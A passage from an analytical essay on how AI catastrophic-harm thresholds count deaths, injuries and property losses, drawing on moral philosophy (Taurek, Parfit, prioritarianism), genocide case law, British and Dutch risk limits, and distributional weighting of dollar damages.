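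The argument for a headcount is that it respects each life equally. If officials can consider who the victims are, they need some way of ranking them, and the rankings that first occur to people are troubling. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, notes that people who favour saving the larger number usually add "other things being equal". They have in mind exceptions such as a victim who is about to discover a wonder drug, or victims who are old and unloved. A headcount allows no such exceptions, and it counts a death in a poor village the same as a death in a financial district. If legislators chose whose deaths should count for more, they might give less weight to deaths in small or unpopular groups.

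Counting every casualty the same also requires equally complete death records, which countries do not have. Countries officially reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, about a third of the excess deaths that WHO estimates. More than 90% of high-income countries had usable figures for total deaths throughout the period, compared with fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income ones. Anyone who applied a casualty threshold to official reports would probably miss the most deaths in the poorest countries.

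### Can deaths be added up?

John Taurek, an American philosopher, thought that numbers should not count at all. He imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, and would still flip it if there were fifty people on the other side. His argument goes roughly like this:

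1. A death is bad because of what it takes from the person who dies.
2. If five people die, each of them loses one life, and nobody loses five.
3. The five deaths are worse for the five, and David's death is worse for David. There is nobody for whom the five deaths add up to a greater loss, so neither outcome is simply worse.
4. Someone who cares equally about all six should give each of them the same chance, and a coin toss does that.

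Taurek has no objection to adding up the value of objects. In a fire, he would save five valuable objects rather than one, because they matter for the value he sees in them. He thinks people are different, because what happens to them matters to them.

Taurek also argues from what David may do. If David owned the drug, he could use it himself without wronging anyone, and Taurek thinks an outsider may choose the outcome that David would. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines this reasoning in a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Taurek's premises are that the second stranger may save his own arm and that everyone else's duty must be the same as that stranger's. Together, these premises imply that a bystander has no duty to save the life rather than the arm.

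The second premise is the weak point, because only the owner of the arm would have to make the sacrifice himself. Even if people have a right to keep their own limbs, it doesn't follow that bystanders have a right to be indifferent between a stranger's limb and a stranger's life.

Parfit answers Taurek's point about sums by arguing that equal concern for each person is what makes larger numbers matter more. A fifth death does not make the other four worse, but it is one more loss, to someone who matters as much as they do. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, distinguishes losses *to* people, which do not sum, from the loss *of* people. Taurek refuses to consider the second kind because he thinks doing so treats people like objects. Sanders concludes that the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

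Taurek's view would make it hard to write any law, because a legislator could not say that 5,000 deaths are worse than one. But a more modest version of his coin toss is plausible. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that numbers count, but that a toss may still be right when the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because fairness can then matter more than the extra life. Similarly, a threshold that separates 50 casualties from 51 does so for administrative convenience.

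Taurek does not think deaths can be summed across people, so for him the 45 deaths in Case A are no better than the 5,000 in Case D. But his idea of equal chances suggests a complaint about Case D, where members of one group died at 46 times the rate of everyone else. If somebody could have foreseen that difference, the group's members were not given an equal chance. Their complaint is about each person's probability of dying, which a casualty total does not measure.

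### Do injuries belong in the same total as deaths?

Taurek also thought that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Many philosophers agree with him about headaches but not about deaths. Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position, known as limited aggregation, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On this view, harms to different people add up only if they are serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake.

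The argument starts from how far people may put their own interests first. Someone may reasonably save their own leg rather than a stranger's life, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. A headache is therefore too trivial to weigh against a death, no matter how many people have one. Losing a leg is serious enough to weigh against a death, so saving enough people's legs can justify letting one person die.

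California's threshold doesn't account for these differences, since it counts a serious injury the same as a death. The 51 injuries needed to cross it could be broken spines or perhaps badly broken wrists. Voorhoeve would count each broken spine as less than a death and might not count the broken wrists at all.

The dollar threshold is harder to defend. If an attack on a payment system took $3.10 from each of 330 million Americans, the total loss would exceed $1 billion and count as catastrophic, while Case A would not. On a limited-aggregation view, one person's loss of $3.10 should not count at all against another person's life.

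Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) objects that views like this break down when risks are small. In a simple version of the problem, a pill cures migraines but kills one user in a billion. Giving it to one person with a migraine seems fine. If so, using it to treat ten billion migraines should also be fine, but then about ten people will die. Anyone who accepts these steps has allowed billions of migraines to outweigh several deaths.

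A defender of limited aggregation can reply that every patient was offered a good bet. That reply is reasonable for pills but weaker for AI, because the people a model puts at risk may gain little or nothing from it.

Horton's objection gives some reason to keep small losses in the total, but not to count a broken wrist as a death, since someone who adds up every harm would still weigh each by its severity. California's equal treatment of deaths and serious injuries therefore needs a practical defence. A decent one is that nobody can know before an attack which victims will survive.

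Limited aggregation does little to address who dies in Cases A and D. One death is always serious enough to weigh against another, so Voorhoeve can add them. The view gives no reason to think 45 deaths in one settlement are worse than 45 across a city, or to object to the uneven pattern in Case D.

### Should worse-off victims count for more?

Prioritarianism is the view that a loss of well-being matters more the worse off the person who suffers it is. Parfit gave its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, and in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) the legal scholar Matthew Adler developed it into a method for judging policies.

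Prioritarians usually consider a person's well-being over a whole life, *w*. They convert it into a moral value, *g(w)*, which rises with well-being but rises more slowly the better off the person is. They then add these values across people. When someone dies early, the loss is

*g(well-being over the full life they would have had) − g(well-being up to their death)*.

Giving priority to the worse off does not always favour the poor when the harm is death. Suppose two people of the same age die. One has had 20 units of well-being and would have reached 60, while the other has had 30 and would have reached 90. The worse-off person loses less, 40 units rather than 60, but each of those units matters more. Whose death counts as the greater harm depends on how much priority the worse off receive.

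| Priority to the worse off | *g(w)* | Weight of the worse-off person's death, if the other death counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *w* | 0.67 |
| Mild | √*w* | 0.82 |
| Moderate | ln *w* | 1.00 |
| Strong | −1/*w* | 1.50 |

Adding up well-being would count the worse-off person's death a third less. In this example, a headcount gives the same answer as moderate priority for the worse off, so it already gives poor victims' deaths more weight than a sum of well-being would.

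Age makes a bigger difference. If two people would each have reached 80 units, and one dies after 10 and the other after 70, moderate priority makes the earlier death count about 16 times as much. Deaths in groups whose members die younger would therefore count for more, even if those groups were no poorer. In the pandemic figures from Faust and colleagues, American Indians and Alaska Natives lost an average of 20.8 years of life per excess death, compared with 14.4 for White people.

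In Case A, prioritarians have reason to add weight only if the residents are badly off or young. If each resident is like the worse-off person in the example, 45 deaths count as 67.5 under strong priority, which is above California's threshold. In Case D, giving members of the small group the same weight brings the total to 7,000, compared with 5,200 if the deaths were evenly spread. But if the group were richer than everyone else, deaths concentrated in it would count as less grave under strong priority than evenly spread deaths, because prioritarians count minority membership only through its effect on how well people's lives go.

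Many people will dislike any formula that counts one life as 1.5 and another as 1. Prioritarians can answer that the weights attach to levels of well-being, so anyone at the same level would get the same weight. This is consistent with anonymity, as the example of Tom and Harriet shows. A more serious objection is practical. A company assessing a possible attack does not know the victims' ages or prospects, and even whether to adjust a weight up or down depends on a moral judgement about which reasonable people disagree. For deaths, a headcount looks like a defensible compromise between people who would give the poor more weight and a calculation that would give them less.

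### Is destroying a community worse than killing the same number of people?

The most distinctive feature of Case A seems to be that a settlement of 60 people loses 45 of them, and none of these views explains it. In 1918, influenza similarly killed more than three quarters of the roughly 260 people in the Inuit settlement of Okak, Labrador, and the survivors abandoned it.

The argument that such an event is worse than the same number of scattered deaths has three premises:

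1. Some good things, such as a language, a religious practice or a local way of making a living, exist only while enough people share them.
2. Scattered deaths leave these things intact, but the deaths of most of a community can end them.
3. Their end is a further loss, which a count of the dead leaves out.

A related idea appears in the Genocide Convention of 1948, which covers killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The Convention does not specify how large the part must be.

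Genocide requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, and judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what counts as a part in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica in 1995. In their 2004 appeal judgment, the judges held that the part must be substantial, meaning significant enough for its destruction to affect the whole group. They started with the number of people targeted, both in absolute terms and relative to the group. They also considered how prominent those people were within the group, whether they were essential to its survival, and how far the perpetrators' control extended. Srebrenica's Muslims numbered about 40,000, roughly 3% of the Muslims in Bosnia, but the judges found them a substantial part, citing the town's strategic importance and its prominence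 as a UN safe area.

Genocide also requires intent. The judges found that Krstić knew of other people's intent to destroy the group but did not share it, so they convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide rather than committing it. An epidemic or a software fault involves no such intent, and even a deliberate attack may not be aimed at a protected group. The convention therefore does not make Case A or Case D genocide. It is relevant to a harm threshold in a narrower way, because the judges had a workable way of assessing how much a loss matters to a group without reducing it to a fixed number or percentage.

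If the residents in Case A belonged to a nation of millions, 60 people would almost certainly be too small a part of it. If the residents were most of the remaining members of a distinct people, 60 could be enough. The convention does not protect villages as such, so the settlement itself would not qualify as a protected group.

In Case D, the effect on the group's future depends on the size of the country. In a country of 1 million people, the group would have 80,000 members and lose 5% of them. In a country of 100 million, it would have 8 million members and lose 0.05%. The group's death rate is 46 times everyone else's in both countries, but the loss might affect the group's future only in the smaller one. Case D may therefore involve a large disparity in death rates without threatening the group's survival.

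Critics of this argument reply that only individuals can be harmed. If the end of a community is bad, it is bad for the people who miss it, and they should count as victims. Giving extra weight to deaths in a small group would also make a death in a large group count for less, which is hard to justify to the family of the person who died.

That reply is persuasive, but it does not justify relying on the headcount in Case A. The 15 survivors lost most of the people they lived with, but they count towards California's total only if severe psychological harm is a serious injury. If it is, there are 60 casualties and the event crosses the threshold. However, 45 deaths scattered across a city would also leave grieving relatives, probably more than 15 of them, so counting grief could put both versions over the threshold. The city's mourners would still have neighbours, schools and workplaces to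 return to, while the survivors in Case A may have lost all of these at once. Counting the dead and the bereaved would not capture that additional loss.

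## Can a limit on total deaths protect the people most at risk?

A limit on total deaths protects the people most at risk only if there are enough of them to push the total over the limit. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations partly address this problem by using two limits. One covers individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person, usually the most exposed one, will die from the hazard. The other covers societal risk, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. The AI thresholds resemble the societal limit, though they usually don't specify a probability, and they include no equivalent of the individual limit.

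### The two limits in Britain and the Netherlands

The British limits appear in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. It sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the middle band, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, so they can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the bottom band, which for individuals means a risk of death below one in a million a year, HSE usually requires no further safety measures.

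| Limit | Who or what it covers | Highest tolerable yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, individual risk | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain, individual risk | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, societal risk | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| Netherlands, individual risk | Death of a person assumed to stay near the site, unprotected, all year | 1 in 1 million |
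| Netherlands, societal risk from nuclear plants | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Netherlands, societal risk from nuclear plants | An accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million |
| Netherlands, societal risk from nuclear plants | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion |

HSE says its top band applies an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection. Below that band, it mostly weighs costs against benefits. The individual limit therefore stops a regulator from imposing a very high risk on a few people for the benefit of many others. HSE asks its staff, in the guide *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, to assess individual risk for hypothetical people at greatest risk, including people who live outside the plant. If a safety measure moves risk onto somebody else, staff must weigh that added risk against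 the measure's benefits.

HSE based Britain's societal limit of 50 deaths on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. California also uses 50, but nothing suggests that its legislators took the number from Britain. Unlike California's rule, HSE's limit counts only deaths and attaches a probability to them.

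According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear limit on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N². For 50 deaths, N is 5 and the limit is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British one. The rules cover different industries, which may explain some of the gap, but societal limits vary widely elsewhere too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Regulators agree more about individual risk, and many use one in a million.

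An individual limit can still have little effect. HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and because hazards that dangerous usually cause a public outcry anyway. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The societal limit seems to have mattered more. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it.

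Averages can also hide the people most at risk. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough for HSE to consider it broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, in more danger. HSE still responded with enforcement and publicity. An individual limit would help such tenants only if somebody calculated their risk separately.

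### What a frequency curve shows, and what it hides

Regulators often display societal risk as an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. Suppose a chemical plant stands in a town of 10,000 people and could have three kinds of accident:

- an accident that kills 5 people, with a yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000;
- an accident that kills 60 people, with a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000;
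- an accident that kills 200 people, with a yearly frequency of 1 in 50,000.

To draw the curve, an analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that are at least as large as each *N*.

| Number of deaths, *N* | Yearly frequency of accidents killing *N* or more |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.00100 + 0.00010 + 0.00002 = 0.00112 |
| 6 to 60 | 0.00010 + 0.00002 = 0.00012 |
| 61 to 200 | 0.00002 |

At 50 deaths, the frequency is 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300, so the plant meets the British societal limit of 1 in 5,000.

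Suppose the same five people, who live beside the fence, would die in every accident. Each has a yearly risk of 0.00112, about 1 in 900, which is 11 times the limit for a member of the public. If everyone in the town were equally likely to be a victim, each resident's risk would be about 1 in 670,000, far below the limit. The curve is the same in both cases, so the danger to the people by the fence shows up only when each person's risk is compared with the individual limit.

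A regulator can set a limit for every size of accident by drawing a line on the same graph. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the line has a slope of 1. The Dutch line has a slope of 2, so those accidents must be a hundred times rarer. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) says that a slope above 1 implies catastrophe aversion, a preference for avoiding many deaths at once even when the expected number of deaths is the same. It also objects that such limits have little theoretical basis, which is a fair complaint given that two countries' limits can differ by a factor of 500.

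An individual limit also distinguishes the two versions of Case A. In one, an incident kills 45 of a settlement's 60 residents. Each resident would have a 75% chance of dying in the incident, so it would breach the British limit for the public if its probability were above 1 in 7,500 a year. In the other, the 45 deaths are scattered at random across a city of 1 million. Even if that incident happened every year, each person's annual risk would be only about 1 in 22,000, so the individual limit would allow 45 deaths a year indefinitely.

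In Case D, where most of the 5,000 dead come from one small group, the effect of the British limit on individual risk depends on the country's population. In a country of 1 million, the event would breach the limit for the group's members if its probability exceeded 1 in 500 a year. In a country of 100 million, the limit would allow such an event every five years. An individual limit caps the risk to the person most at risk but does not require risks to be equal, so the 46-fold gap in death rates could remain.

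A limit on each person's risk would be far too weak on its own for a global catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk of such a catastrophe, similar to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, that probability would amount to 160 expected deaths. The paper argues that a risk of this kind is negligible only if expected deaths are well below one. The British public limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year if applied worldwide.

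### Why fairness and avoiding catastrophe can conflict

A regulator who uses both limits to protect exposed individuals and prevent large disasters has two aims that can conflict. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that catastrophe aversion can conflict with risk equity, the preference for spreading a given total risk evenly over people.

A policy that gives each of two people an independent 50% risk of death has one expected death. So does a policy under which one of them is certain to die and the other is safe.

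| Policy | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One person is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Let *u(n)* stand for how good the regulator considers an outcome with *n* deaths. A regulator who prefers the even spread must hold that

¼*u(0)* + ½*u(1)* + ¼*u(2)* > *u(1)*.

Subtracting ½*u(1)* from both sides and doubling gives

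½*u(0)* + ½*u(2)* > *u(1)*.

A regulator who favours equity would rather take an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. In Keeney's terms, any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equity must be risk prone. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite preference.

The result does not depend on anyone being certain to die. If two people have independent risks of 10% and 30%, and a regulator changes them to 20% each, the probability that both die rises from 3% to 4%. The probability that neither dies rises from 63% to 64%. In general, if the risks are *p* and a larger *q*, moving an amount *δ* from the more exposed person to the other raises the probability of two deaths by

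*δ(q − p − δ)*,

which is positive until the move reverses their positions. The probability of no deaths rises by the same amount, so the expected number of deaths stays fixed while the extremes become likelier. For larger groups, a regulator can even out the risks through a series of such moves, each of which spreads out the possible death tolls a little more.

The conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding multiple deaths is often tiny when risks are independent. If one person has a yearly risk of 2 in 10,000 and another has none, sharing the risk equally creates a 1 in 100 million chance that both die. Few regulators would leave one person facing a risk twice the British limit to avoid that. Large disasters usually happen because many people's risks depend on the same event, and Keeney's proof leaves out that dependence.

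### Fair chances or fair results?

Keeney also assumes that a regulator's preferences depend only on the number of deaths. An older example from the economist Peter Diamond, published in 1967, suggests that this omits something. Rheinberger and Treich present a version with two people and a coin toss:

| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Fair coin | Only the first person lives | Only the second person lives |
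| Fixed victim | Only the first person lives | Only the first person lives |

Each arrangement has one expected death, so a regulator who simply adds up expected well-being is indifferent between all three. Diamond thought the fair coin was better than the fixed victim. If the two people's deaths are equally bad, standard decision theory implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as bad as either one. But the toss gives the person who would have been the fixed victim a chance to live. Diamond concluded that society may have a reason to prefer the toss, even though individuals choosing for themselves would follow the standard theory.

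This changes what Keeney's result means. The fair coin and the fixed victim both lead to exactly one death, so a scale based only on the number of deaths must rank them equally. If fair chances matter in themselves, a regulator can value them without preferring riskier gambles over the number of deaths, and can consistently dislike catastrophes as well. The regulator still has to trade these two values off against each other, because an even spread of independent risks makes two deaths possible.

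A person who dies after losing a fair coin toss is no better off than one who was certain to die, and the chance of surviving may have done them little good. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore separate the fairness of the process that assigns risks from the fairness of how deaths are eventually distributed. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives priority to the outcome. If a regulator knows that one of two people will die but not which, it already knows how unequal the outcome will be, and Fleurbaey thinks it should judge the policy on that basis.

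With his method, the regulator finds, for each possible result, the level of well-being that would be equally good if everybody had it, and then averages those levels over the possible results. In this example, a survivor has a well-being of 1 and a victim 0, and the regulator uses the square root to give priority to the worse off. Under shared fate, the equivalent level is 1 if both people live and 0 if both die, so the average is 0.5. Under the fair coin and the fixed victim, one person always lives and one always dies. The average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, and squaring that gives a level of 0.25 in both cases.

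Fleurbaey's method therefore ranks shared fate best, although it is the most catastrophic of the three arrangements, and ranks a fair toss and a fixed victim equally. An example from the economist Thomas Schelling, quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, shows why someone might prefer shared fate. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Schelling thought they should fly together. Each person has a 75% chance of survival however they divide themselves up, but if they fly separately, exactly one will die and three will grieve, while if they fly together, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies.

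If people face a risk that would kill all of them or none, fewer survivors are likely to be bereaved, but it is more likely that nobody survives. The US president and vice president travel separately because the country would suffer more from losing both. A small community could be in a similar position if its language or way of life depends on some members surviving.

Another drawback of Fleurbaey's method is that it can reject an arrangement that gives everyone a better chance of survival. With the square root, it ranks a shared fate with a 50% chance of survival above independent risks with a 55% chance each. A resident told to accept the lower chance for the sake of equality could reasonably object.

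### When risks depend on one another

The fair coin is both equal and free of any chance of two deaths, so equity and catastrophe aversion can agree. This works because the two risks depend on each other. If each of two people has a 50% risk, the distribution of deaths can be anywhere between the extremes in this table:

| How the risks are related | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
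| Exactly one person dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends Keeney's result to dependent risks. Avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk more equally still conflict whenever moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not reduce the correlation between their risks. The two aims agree only if the correlation falls enough to offset the greater chance of two deaths that comes from equalising the risks.

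That can happen when people share a scarce means of protection, as in a lottery for the last dose of a medicine. It is harder to arrange for pandemics and cyberattacks, which tend to endanger many people at once. Engineers can sometimes reduce the correlation directly. If the 40 hospitals in Case C used different dosing software, a single fault could not affect all of them, although each hospital would still be exposed to its own supplier's mistakes.

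Regulators may not know how risks are related. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone. If a planner fully protects two and leaves the third certain to collapse, exactly one will fall. If each has a one-in-three chance of collapse, the expected number is still one, but anywhere from none to three could fall. The probability of losing all three could be anywhere from zero to one in three, depending on how the failures are related.

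Blanchet and colleagues prove that this holds generally in Keeney's model. One allocation is more equal than another exactly when it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows, and usually more. The range includes good possibilities as well as bad ones, so equality doesn't necessarily make a disaster more likely, but it does make the total harder to guarantee. They assume that the planner knows nothing about how the risks are related, which is too pessimistic for earthquakes but perhaps less so for a new technology.

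### Does the public fear catastrophes more than scattered deaths?

Most surveys find that people are more willing to accept deaths in one large accident than the same number spread across small ones. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about lives, and classify 13 as showing this catastrophe acceptance, 3 as showing aversion and 3 as mixed. Regulators, however, have sometimes justified strict limits on large accidents by saying that the public fears them more than the same number of deaths in small ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this view of public attitudes in 1975.

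In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate ones. Only 20% thought the single accident would be worse, while 67% thought separate ones would be. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have saved more lives on average.

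Some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophes may be a preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give 50 northerners a 5% risk and 50 southerners a 15% risk. All but one chose equal doses, which also made the number of deaths less predictable. People almost always preferred the option they considered fairer, so their answers are little evidence of how they would feel about large death tolls if fairness were not involved.

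Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, came closer to separating the two. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one person out of 100, not yet identified, and an independent 1% risk of death for each of the 100. Of the 118, 100 preferred the certain death, which rules out more than one death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

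Wording and context also affect the answers. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. 72% chose the certain result when the options were worded as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when equivalent options were worded as deaths. People have shown catastrophe aversion about nuclear accidents but catastrophe acceptance about road accidents. All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they are weak evidence about a pandemic that could kill millions.

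The surveys still weaken one possible defence of the single-incident rule in the American AI laws, which is that the public considers 60 deaths in one incident worse than 60 separate deaths. Legislators could defend the rule on practical grounds instead, for instance that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments.

### Could regulators apply an individual limit to AI?

Koessler and colleagues describe individual and societal limits in other industries but recommend neither for AI and propose no numbers. They think regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies do not bear all the harm from a disaster, so they have weaker incentives to choose a strict limit and less legitimacy to choose one for everybody else.

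None of the company frameworks or laws described earlier sets a limit on the risk to any one person. California and New York require reports of some incidents with a single victim, but only after somebody has been hurt, so this duty does not cap anyone's risk beforehand.

The main obstacle is estimating the risk. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to draw on, and their models may fail in new ways. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant information is divided, because companies know what their models can do while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society. A binding limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack,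 so that no assessor controls the final figure.

Analysts need even more information to apply an individual limit than a societal one. They have to estimate the probability of an attack and then the probability that it kills a particular person. Suppose experts put the yearly probability of the attack in Case A somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If a resident has a 75% chance of dying in the attack, their yearly risk is between 1 in 133,000 and 1 in 133. The lower risk is well within the British limit for the public, and the higher one is 75 times the limit. The calculation also assumes that the experts know which settlement the attackers would choose.

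The members of the public most exposed to harm from a chemical plant are usually its neighbours. US regulators consider individual risk within 1 mile of a nuclear plant and societal risk within 50 miles. Harm from an AI model has no such boundary, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI limits may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. Attackers can also pick their targets after learning where defences are weakest, so the most exposed people may change from month to month.

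Regulators would have to decide how many models and dangers one limit covers. If ten developers could each impose a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 on the same person, that person could face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A combined limit for AI would protect people better than separate ones, but somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

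These difficulties are smaller where harm is frequent enough to measure. In Case C, a fault in dosing software kills 200 patients from one minority across 40 hospitals. If those hospitals treated 100,000 patients from that minority during the year, each patient's risk was 1 in 500, which is 20 times the British limit for the public. Individual risk adds up over the year, so nobody would have to predict an attack or decide whether the deaths were one incident or forty. The hospitals would still need to pool their records and calculate the minority's risk separately.

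## Is a billion dollars of damage the same loss everywhere?

California's $1 billion threshold adds up the value of damaged or lost property, so it mostly measures harm to people who own property. In a region where every household owned $500 worth of goods, an attack would have to take everything from more than 2 million households to cross the threshold. Where houses are worth $400,000 each, destroying just over 2,500 of them would be enough.

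### What a damage figure leaves out

Analysts usually value damage at the cost of repairing or replacing what a disaster destroyed. That figure is useful to insurers and builders, but it is a poor guide to how much people suffer. *Unbreakable*, a World Bank study of natural disasters (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017), explains that the same loss hurts poor people more because they depend on fewer assets, live closer to subsistence and have little or no savings. When a disaster hits them, they also lose two to three times as large a share of their wealth as other people do.

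Poor people also get less help. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6% of the very poor sought government support, compared with almost 90% of the well-off. Some of the losses last for years. After Ethiopia's famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets took a decade to rebuild their herds, and children who were under three at the famine's height were less likely to finish primary school. A damage estimate based on the market value of the dead animals would leave out both the slow recovery and the lost schooling.

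Damage figures omit later losses for richer people too. The *Global Assessment Report (GAR) 2025*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), puts the direct cost of disasters at $180–200 billion a year between 2001 and 2020. Including knock-on effects and damage to ecosystems raises its figure to more than $2.3 trillion a year, though much of that is hard to price. In *Natural hazards cost the world 90 million jobs every year*, Zhang and Rentschler link disasters and extreme heat in 132 countries to a yearly loss of work equivalent to about 90 million full-time jobs. Lost wages are probably not property under California's definition, so a worker who owns nothing and loses a job might add nothing to the total.

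### Weighting a dollar by who loses it

Economists can correct for some of this with a distributional weight, a factor that makes a dollar lost by a poorer person count for more than a dollar lost by a richer one. The usual formula is

*w* = (reference income / income)^*η*.

The reference income is the income at which a dollar has a weight of 1. The exponent *η* is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If *η* is 0, every dollar counts the same, as in California's law. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if *η* is 1.4, it is worth 38% as much.

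The formula follows from economists' common assumption that a person with income *c* has a well-being, or utility, of *c*^(1−*η*)/(1−*η*), or ln *c* when *η* is 1. One more dollar then adds *c*^(−*η*) to their utility. The weight is what a dollar adds at the person's own income, divided by what it adds at the reference income.

In Case B, a cyberattack destroys $300 of property for each of 2 million people with incomes near $1,000 a year. With a reference income of $50,000, each dollar they lose has a weight of 50 if *η* is 1 and about 239 if *η* is 1.4.

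An attack could instead destroy $1.2 billion of equipment in a fully insured data centre. The insurers would repay the owner and pass the cost on to their shareholders and customers. If 10 million people shared it equally, each would lose $120. The table shows how much the two losses count under two assumptions about how rich those 10 million people are.

| Loss | Damage in dollars | Weighted loss, *η* = 1 | Weighted loss, *η* = 1.4 |
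|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, incomes of $1,000 | $600 million | $30 billion | $143 billion |
| Data centre, incomes of $50,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Data centre, incomes of $150,000 | $1.2 billion | $400 million | $258 million |

In unweighted dollars, the data centre loss crosses California's threshold and Case B does not, but with weights Case B is at least 25 times as large. Economists disagree about the right value of *η*, which strongly affects the size of the gap but hardly affects the ranking. Even if the data centre's costs fall on people with incomes of $50,000, Case B is the larger weighted loss at any *η* above about 0.18.

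The comparison counts only the lost equipment. If shopkeepers in a poor region relied on a payment service run by the data centre, they might also lose several days' trade, which the weighted total would leave out.

### When the loss is a large share of income

The weight formula counts every lost dollar as if it were the first. This is accurate for people who lose $120 out of $50,000, but not for people who lose $300 out of a $1,000 income. The last dollar they lose matters more than the first, because by then they have only about $700 left.

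The exact calculation is simple with logarithmic utility, where *η* is 1. Each person in Case B loses

ln(1,000) − ln(700) = 0.357

units of well-being, while the weight formula gives 0.300. At an income of $50,000, a dollar is worth 1/50,000 of a unit, so each person's loss is equivalent to about $17,800. The total is about $36 billion rather than $30 billion. If *η* is 1.4, the same correction raises $143 billion to about $183 billion.

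The $30 billion figure is still correct for a slightly different comparison. With logarithmic utility, people who lose the same share of their income lose the same amount of well-being, so Case B is exactly as bad as 2 million people on $50,000 losing $15,000 each, or $30 billion in total. It is also as bad as a $36 billion loss spread across so many people on $50,000 that each loses very little.

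The weight formula badly understates heavier losses. If the attack took $900 from each person, the formula would give 0.9 units and the logarithm 2.3. As the loss approaches a person's whole income, the logarithmic loss grows without limit. That may describe starvation fairly, but a few destitute people could then dominate any total.

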